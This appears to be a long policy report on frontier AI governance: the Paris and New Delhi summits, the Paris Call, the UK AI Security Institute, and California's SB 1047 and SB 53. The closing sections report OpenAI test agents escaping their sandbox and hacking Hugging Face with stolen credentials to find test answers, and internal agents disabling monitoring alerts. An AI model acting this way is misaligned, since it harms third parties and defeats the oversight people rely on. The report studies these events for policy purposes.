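*President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House fact sheet of 23 January, gives the main official explanation for the revocation. It argues that Biden's order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. It also objects to "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development.

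The first point is weak as a complaint about the reporting duty. BIS expected 5,000 hours of work a year, shared among at most 15 rich companies. BIS wanted the rule, and its estimate leaves out the risk of handing over information it called "extremely sensitive". But even ten times as many hours would cost little compared with the training run. Biden's order also covered civil rights, consumer protection and employment, and the complaint may have been more about those parts.

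The Action Plan makes a better argument when it says that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". A government that knows about every large training run is better placed to license them, and the 2023 white paper had discussed licences as a possible later step. Someone could oppose the reports for this reason even while accepting that they were little burden. But licensing may have been unlikely, since it would probably have needed an act of Congress. The plan also quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This objection doesn't fit the reporting duty well, because the compute threshold exempted nearly everyone except the incumbents.

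Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked in the Biden White House, told the IAPP that the revocation would embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes abroad. The industry had long argued that it could adopt good practices voluntarily, and he said the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment" on that claim. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution expected more continuity, pointing out that much of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI. He also doubted that the new administration would want advanced models to reach China or other hostile actors.

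On testing, Kerry's expectation has held up better, since more companies were cooperating with CAISI by mid-2026 than had signed agreements under Biden. But these companies chose to take part, and their cooperation is not evidence about developers that stay away. The administration eventually wanted something more formal, though in December 2025 Trump was still working to remove AI rules, with an order against state laws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which alarmed federal officials. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models" before release but does not require them to. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a reversal of course.

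## The Paris summit's change of emphasis and the summits that followed

France and India co-chaired the third AI summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Companies had promised at Seoul to produce safety frameworks by then, but the organisers had other priorities. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and the Paris closing statement does not contain the word "frontier". The word returned to summit diplomacy in 2026, first in New Delhi, where it had little connection to danger, and then in Paris, where the connection was considerable.

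### Counting the words

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is about as long as the Seoul Declaration, so the two are easy to compare. The counts below leave out titles and lists of signatories. The last row covers the Paris Call, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron arranged in November 2026.

| Document | "Frontier" | "Safety" | "Severe risks" |
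|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Word counts like these are crude. The Bletchley text never uses the phrase "severe risks", but in the UK government's copy its signatories warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Counting "safety" is also unreliable, because the Paris Call is almost entirely about dangerous models but uses the word no more often than the 2025 statement.

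One of the four uses of "safety" in the 2025 statement is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and another is in a list with sustainable development, gender equality and consumer protection. The statement mentions risk only once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which presumably means false and misleading content. At Bletchley, disinformation had been a secondary worry, something that frontier AI might amplify. The statement mentions none of the main worries from Bletchley and Seoul, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

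The signatories praise the earlier summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, as leaders had done at Seoul. The statement does not mention the companies' deadline or the thresholds that ministers had wanted to propose by the Paris summit.

### What replaced them

The Paris signatories set out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
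- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

"Sustainable" occurs five times in the text and "safety" four times. At the summit, nine countries, including Kenya, India, Germany and France, founded a platform to support public-interest AI, meaning shared data, models and computing power that serve the public. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private.

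Few of these themes were new. The Bletchley signatories had mentioned the digital divide, and the ministers at Seoul gave about as much space to innovation and inclusivity as to safety. The Paris signatories wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", but the Seoul ministers' statement had already encouraged developers to consider their "energy and resource consumption". The larger change was that the Paris organisers left out the kind of long passage on severe risks from frontier models that had appeared at Seoul, so access and sustainability were almost the only themes left.

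Officials nevertheless presented the summit as a continuation. An EU memo, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), says the summit follows from Bletchley and Seoul, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), an Australian government notice, says the statement builds on the two earlier declarations. The summit did continue the series of meetings, but calling its statement a continuation of the earlier declarations is a stretch.

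### Who signed, and who refused

The organisers counted 58 countries in their list of signatories from the final day, a figure that Business Standard (2025) and many other outlets repeated. The list includes Estonia twice, so the correct figure is 57. The countries include China, India, Brazil and all 27 members of the European Union. Fifteen other bodies signed, among them the United Nations, the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. None of the large American developers is on the list.

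This was about twice as many countries as had signed at Bletchley or Seoul. China, which had signed at Bletchley but stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, signed again. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summits, refused. The other eight of the ten countries that had adopted the Seoul Declaration all signed in Paris.

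Vice President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that safety concerns should not all be abandoned, though most accounts of the speech leave this out. Most of his argument was about regulation, which he thought could kill a young industry.

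The American government seems not to have published a separate explanation for refusing to sign the statement. The statement does not mention frontier models, so Vance's speech cannot have been a reply to it on that subject. The government more likely objected to the statement's support for United Nations work on AI governance and its call for "a global reflection" that includes gender equality and sustainable development. Trump had attacked policies of both kinds three weeks earlier, in the order that revoked Biden's order on AI.

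A British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington. The timing made people suspicious, but the complaint about security describes the text fairly. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", but the ministers' statement at Seoul took the same approach and still covered chemical and biological weapons.

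The two governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, if their explanations are sincere. Vance thought the world was worrying too much about AI safety, while the British thought the statement had too little on one part of AI safety. The text was settled before Vance spoke. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note circulated on 7 February, attached it as the version "to be adopted" in Paris. The French and Indian organisers and the governments they consulted had dropped frontier AI themselves, without American pressure on the day.

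### The argument over the agenda

In the summit statement, the organisers argue that AI is changing every society and that there is an "urgency to narrow the inequalities" and help developing countries build their own capacity. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, so a summit devoted to a dozen companies' most advanced models gives them little to do. They want to know whether their citizens will be able to use AI, in which languages and at what price, and how it will affect jobs. The number of signatures suggests that many governments found this persuasive, though a text that commits them to so little is also easier to sign.

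Several people who worked on AI safety criticized the summit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought governments were moving too slowly on security and on the economic disruption to come. Yoshua Bengio, who unlike Amodei does not sell a frontier model, similarly wrote that the science showed major risks arriving soon enough that leaders should take them much more seriously.

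The two sides' positions were compatible. A government can want cheaper access to AI and also want to know whether a new model helps people make weapons, and the Seoul ministers had put both in one document. The critics objected to what the organisers had removed, and the case for a wider agenda gives no reason for removing it. Their worry about timing has also held up well. By November 2026 Macron himself was warning of "real risks to our collective security".

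### The label in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio had a particular reason to be disappointed because he chaired the International AI Safety Report. At Bletchley, governments had commissioned this review of the scientific evidence for leaders to use in Paris. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit.

The International AI Safety Report usually uses the term "general-purpose AI" rather than "frontier AI". Ministers at Seoul had described the interim edition as a study of "the risks associated with frontier AI", though its title, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, used a third term, "advanced AI". The second edition, published in February 2026, kept "general-purpose AI".

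That choice suits a scientific review. Whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with its rivals, so evidence about a model from 2023 remains evidence about the same category after better models appear. The report could also cover harms such as fraud and fake images, which don't require the best model available. But the category includes many models that nobody proposes to regulate as potential weapons risks. A legislator who relied on the report would still need a way to identify the few models that matter most, which the term "frontier" was supposed to provide.

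### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi. Its main themes were close to those of Paris: access, development, skills and the needs of poorer countries. More than eighty countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom as well as China. The United States still opposed international rules, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

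The word "frontier" returned in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by leading international developers and several Indian companies. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second was to improve the testing of models in more languages and local settings, particularly in the developing world.

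Both commitments would be useful, because governments have little data of their own on who uses chatbots for what, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. But neither covers severe risks, thresholds or decisions to hold back a model, which were the whole subject of the companies' commitments at Seoul. In these commitments, "frontier" referred to a group of companies. Some of the Indian signatories, such as the start-up Sarvam AI, were not building models that match the most advanced ones, so they would hardly have counted as frontier developers under the Seoul definition.

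### The Paris Call, November 2026

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About fifty people joined by video, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among them.

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and says the statement "remains open to new endorsements". The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian copy lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs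 and Sakana AI. The Dutch copy omits only Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and doesn't explain why. Four research and advocacy groups also signed, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

The copies also differ slightly in wording. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add "verification". The Canadian version is probably an earlier draft, which would mean someone thought verification important enough to add at the last moment.

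The absentees matter more than these discrepancies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Only five of the twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several other signatories make specialised products. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for video avatars, so signing the Call is no better evidence that a company is at the frontier than signing at Seoul was.

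The signatories went further than the Seoul companies had on two points. Developers promised ways to shut down models within their control "including during training and internal use". The Seoul companies had made a firm commitment only to assess models before deployment, and by late 2026 much of the worry was about models that companies use privately to do their own research. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight, whereas at Seoul each company had set its own thresholds.

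Both promises have limits. Companies can comply only with standards that exist, and most of the signatory countries outside the European Union had no binding safety standards for frontier models. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already decides which outsiders see its models could reasonably read this as permission to keep doing so. The Call has no deadlines or penalties, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power.

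The other terms mostly concern information. Governments and companies are to warn each other quickly about serious incidents, agree on how to classify them, and publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" (altering an openly released model so that it stops refusing harmful requests) but promise no particular remedy. The signatories also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

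The Call uses "frontier models" throughout without defining the term, so readers have to know roughly which models it means. It covers the same dangers that were discussed in 2023, from cyberattacks to loss of control. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, a United Nations Security Council meeting and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as earlier work that prepared the way. They don't mention the New Delhi summit or the one Macron hosted 21 months earlier.

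### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain had done more than any other government to promote the term "frontier AI". On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The United States made a similar change to its institute that June.

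The renaming removed "safety" from the institute's name, but "frontier" stayed in use. In December 2025 the institute published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on its tests of leading models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), from October, promises more sharing of information on "frontier AI risks and capabilities". After the change of name, the institute still worked on loss of control, which many people would call a safety issue. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and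 control it.

Legislation has moved much more slowly. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". More than two years later there was no bill. Breese's openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

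Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to risk. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy. No law gives the authorities access to models or the power to stop a dangerous one, and companies have no general duty to report incidents or supply safety evidence before a release. The institute therefore depends on developers' cooperation, much as its American counterpart does.

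The committee's use of "frontier" shows how loose the term still was in the country that had popularised it. The committee's summary first distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools "because it can serve many purposes", which is true of any general-purpose model, including small and old ones. Two sentences later, "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Legislators drafting a bill would have to choose between these meanings, since the first would cover far more companies than the handful in Labour's manifesto.

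Burnham began with international action. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it. People must be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how well developers manage the risks, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. That would go much further than the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to involve outsiders.

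A G20 agreement would need the support of the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. Burnham told the committee that some people in the leading laboratories were worried about the speed of development and wanted governments to act. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, was less sure the laboratories would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

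In the UK, the closest thing to an AI law before Parliament was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It toughens the rules for essential services such as energy and health, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall mostly on organisations that AI-assisted hackers might attack, not on the companies that develop the models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the bill allows further requirements to be added, but that Burnham accepted it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

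When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. He hopes to have these at the G20 summit in November 2027. If he keeps to that order, a British law on the most powerful models looks unlikely before 2028. He conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit, but as of 2 December 2026 his government had no timetable for a bill.

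## California from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

California is home to most of the leading American AI developers, and its legislature has twice passed a bill about their most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Both bills used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the figure from Biden's executive order. But SB 1047 would have required developers to make their models reasonably safe, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain how they manage the risks and to do what they said.

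### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. At 2023 prices the two thresholds were nearly equivalent, but as computing got cheaper, the cost threshold would gradually have exempted models above the compute threshold.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. Companies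 that rent out large computing clusters would have had to evaluate whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, that would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A new Board of Frontier Models, inside the state's Government Operations Agency, would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. It could also have changed the definition of a covered model by regulation, so updating an outdated threshold would not have required a new act of the legislature.

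Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its explainer *California’s SB 53* that critics thought the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies.

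In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, so regulating the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, including whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

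These objections imply opposite faults in the bill. If small models can be dangerous, the bill covered too little, which is a reason to add rules for small models but only a weak reason to have none for large ones. The complaint about basic functions implies that the bill covered too much. That would be a good argument about software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how the software is used. It is less convincing for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the model has that ability in any product.

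Newsom had a stronger argument when he asked for rules based on evidence about where AI abilities were heading, since nobody had shown that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025 and based its principles on an "ethos of 'trust but verify'".

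A later Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues, explains the reasoning. Legislators risk writing bad rules into law if they act early and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and the evidence they gather helps legislators decide on further rules.

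The working group drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their own models' risks. The group therefore recommended public information on risks and safeguards, third-party assessments, and an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also suggested protecting employees who report serious risks even when the company has broken no law, because releasing a model against the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal.

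On Newsom's objection about size, the working group agreed that no single threshold was adequate. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which has a compute threshold but also lets the regulator consider benchmark results, the number of users and other measures. The group wanted California to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. It also warned against thresholds based on company size. Small firms can build influential and risky models, as it thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had, and a rule for large firms might cover established businesses in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

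Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. It still used a fixed compute threshold, and it added a revenue test despite the group's warning.

### The definitions in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law's definitions build on one another.

SB 53 defines a foundation model in the usual way, by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. The definition covers thousands of models, many of them small.

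A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Without this rule, a company could stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

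A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company can therefore be a frontier developer before it finishes its first large model.

This last condition seems to leave a gap when two companies train the same model. If one releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the result is probably a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations on it, so on a natural reading neither is a frontier developer and nobody owes duties for the model.

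A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large group is assessed on the group's revenue. This definition partly addresses the working group's concern about company size, because the law doesn't cover a bank or retailer of any size that is only experimenting with AI, unless it also passes the compute threshold.

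Catastrophic risk is the most complicated definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
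- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both harm on this scale and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as separate ways to qualify. Among other exclusions, the statute leaves out harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices.

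The condition about human oversight excludes many cyberattacks. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a power company that could do several billion dollars of damage, the risk would not be "catastrophic" under the cyberattack provision, because a human was supervising the model. A July 2025 draft had included models that "assist in a cyberattack".

SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers have duties, and its definition of catastrophic risk to determine what those duties cover. A model's danger does not affect whether it counts as a frontier model, which avoids the main difficulty with the danger-based definition in the 2023 white paper.

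### What developers must do

All frontier developers have some duties, and large ones have considerably more.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
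| Risk from internal use | None | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
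| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its security for unreleased weights, and its use of third parties to assess risk. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or require a particular test, so a developer with low standards could comply by describing them accurately and following them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

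The rules on internal use are more demanding than the Seoul commitments. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

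A developer may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only a large frontier developer can incur it. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue a developer of any size. The $1 million maximum penalty is low for large developers. It is a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first offence with the cheapest covered model, and a company at the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours.

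### What legislators removed

SB 53 lost many of its stronger provisions between July and September 2025. The table compares the law with drafts from that summer. It draws on the September analysis and the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models of a company that had trained one above 10^26 operations | Only models above 10^26 operations |
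| Revenue test for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developers disclose whether they have it | Not mentioned |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
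| Changes to the definitions | Attorney general makes them by regulation | Legislature makes them after receiving advice |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July draft set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the final law lowered it to 50.

The committee wrote that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations continued to oppose the bill unless it was amended further, although the committee thought some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

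The associations' best argument was that the law should regulate models by their risk, not by the size of their developer, and they could quote the working group in support. But they overstated the problem by writing that the bill covered models only if the developer had $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts. The associations also called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The law bases the penalty on severity, so a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late form.

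Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalise what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since a company that already publishes a framework would have to change little under a rule that makes its rivals publish one too. But its worry was reasonable, because some companies did later weaken their voluntary pledges, as the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026.

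The loss of the audits probably mattered most. The working group had wanted companies to write their own rules and outsiders to check them, but without audits SB 53 relied mainly on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers. Late amendments also weakened the whistleblower provisions by limiting who was eligible, which Winshell (2025) criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong. But the new protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents, not engineers on other teams or outside testers.

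The change in which models are covered has attracted less attention. Under the July draft, once a company had trained one model above 10^26 operations, its smaller models would have been covered too, unless it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law does not cover models below the threshold, even those made by the largest developer in the state. This exclusion matters a great deal if companies can build highly capable models with less compute.

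Newsom had objected to SB 1047's compute threshold, but he then signed SB 53, which uses the same one. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a threshold that picks out the wrong models does more harm when the law can stop a release than when it requires a report. But SB 53 could just as easily create the false sense of security he warned about, since it also leaves out small, specialised models and requires less of the large ones than SB 1047 would have.

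### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law creates no public register of the companies that have complied. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state in confidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual report on incidents. As of early December 2026, outsiders could therefore check the published documents but not whether a company had sent the confidential ones.

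The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul commitments, checked the published documents. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law, promising to assess each new model in four categories, including cyber offence and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

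OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and publish summaries of the assessments they make under them. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it apparently failed to publish the results. If it didn't assign them, it seems to have broken its own rules. A court might still accept that the two documents together form one framework.

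OpenAI had already faced a complaint under SB 53 in February over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general does not seem to have brought a case under the law over any of these releases.

The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had promised specific tiers for specific risks, and a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

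#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to a later court complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

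This was close to what the authors of the 2023 white paper had worried about, a model escaping control and attacking a third party. Yet the state said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, Pho writes. The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
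- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in the attack at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Only SB 53's provision on deception arguably applied, and it requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft also covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and it covered deception whether or not it raised the risk of catastrophe. The attack would have been more likely to qualify under that draft. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that the attack was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

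The provision on deception may matter more for another of OpenAI's disclosures. According to Boone, the company reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside testing, and if it materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot know whether OpenAI filed one.

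In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

#### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents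 during testing but had publicly disclosed 27.

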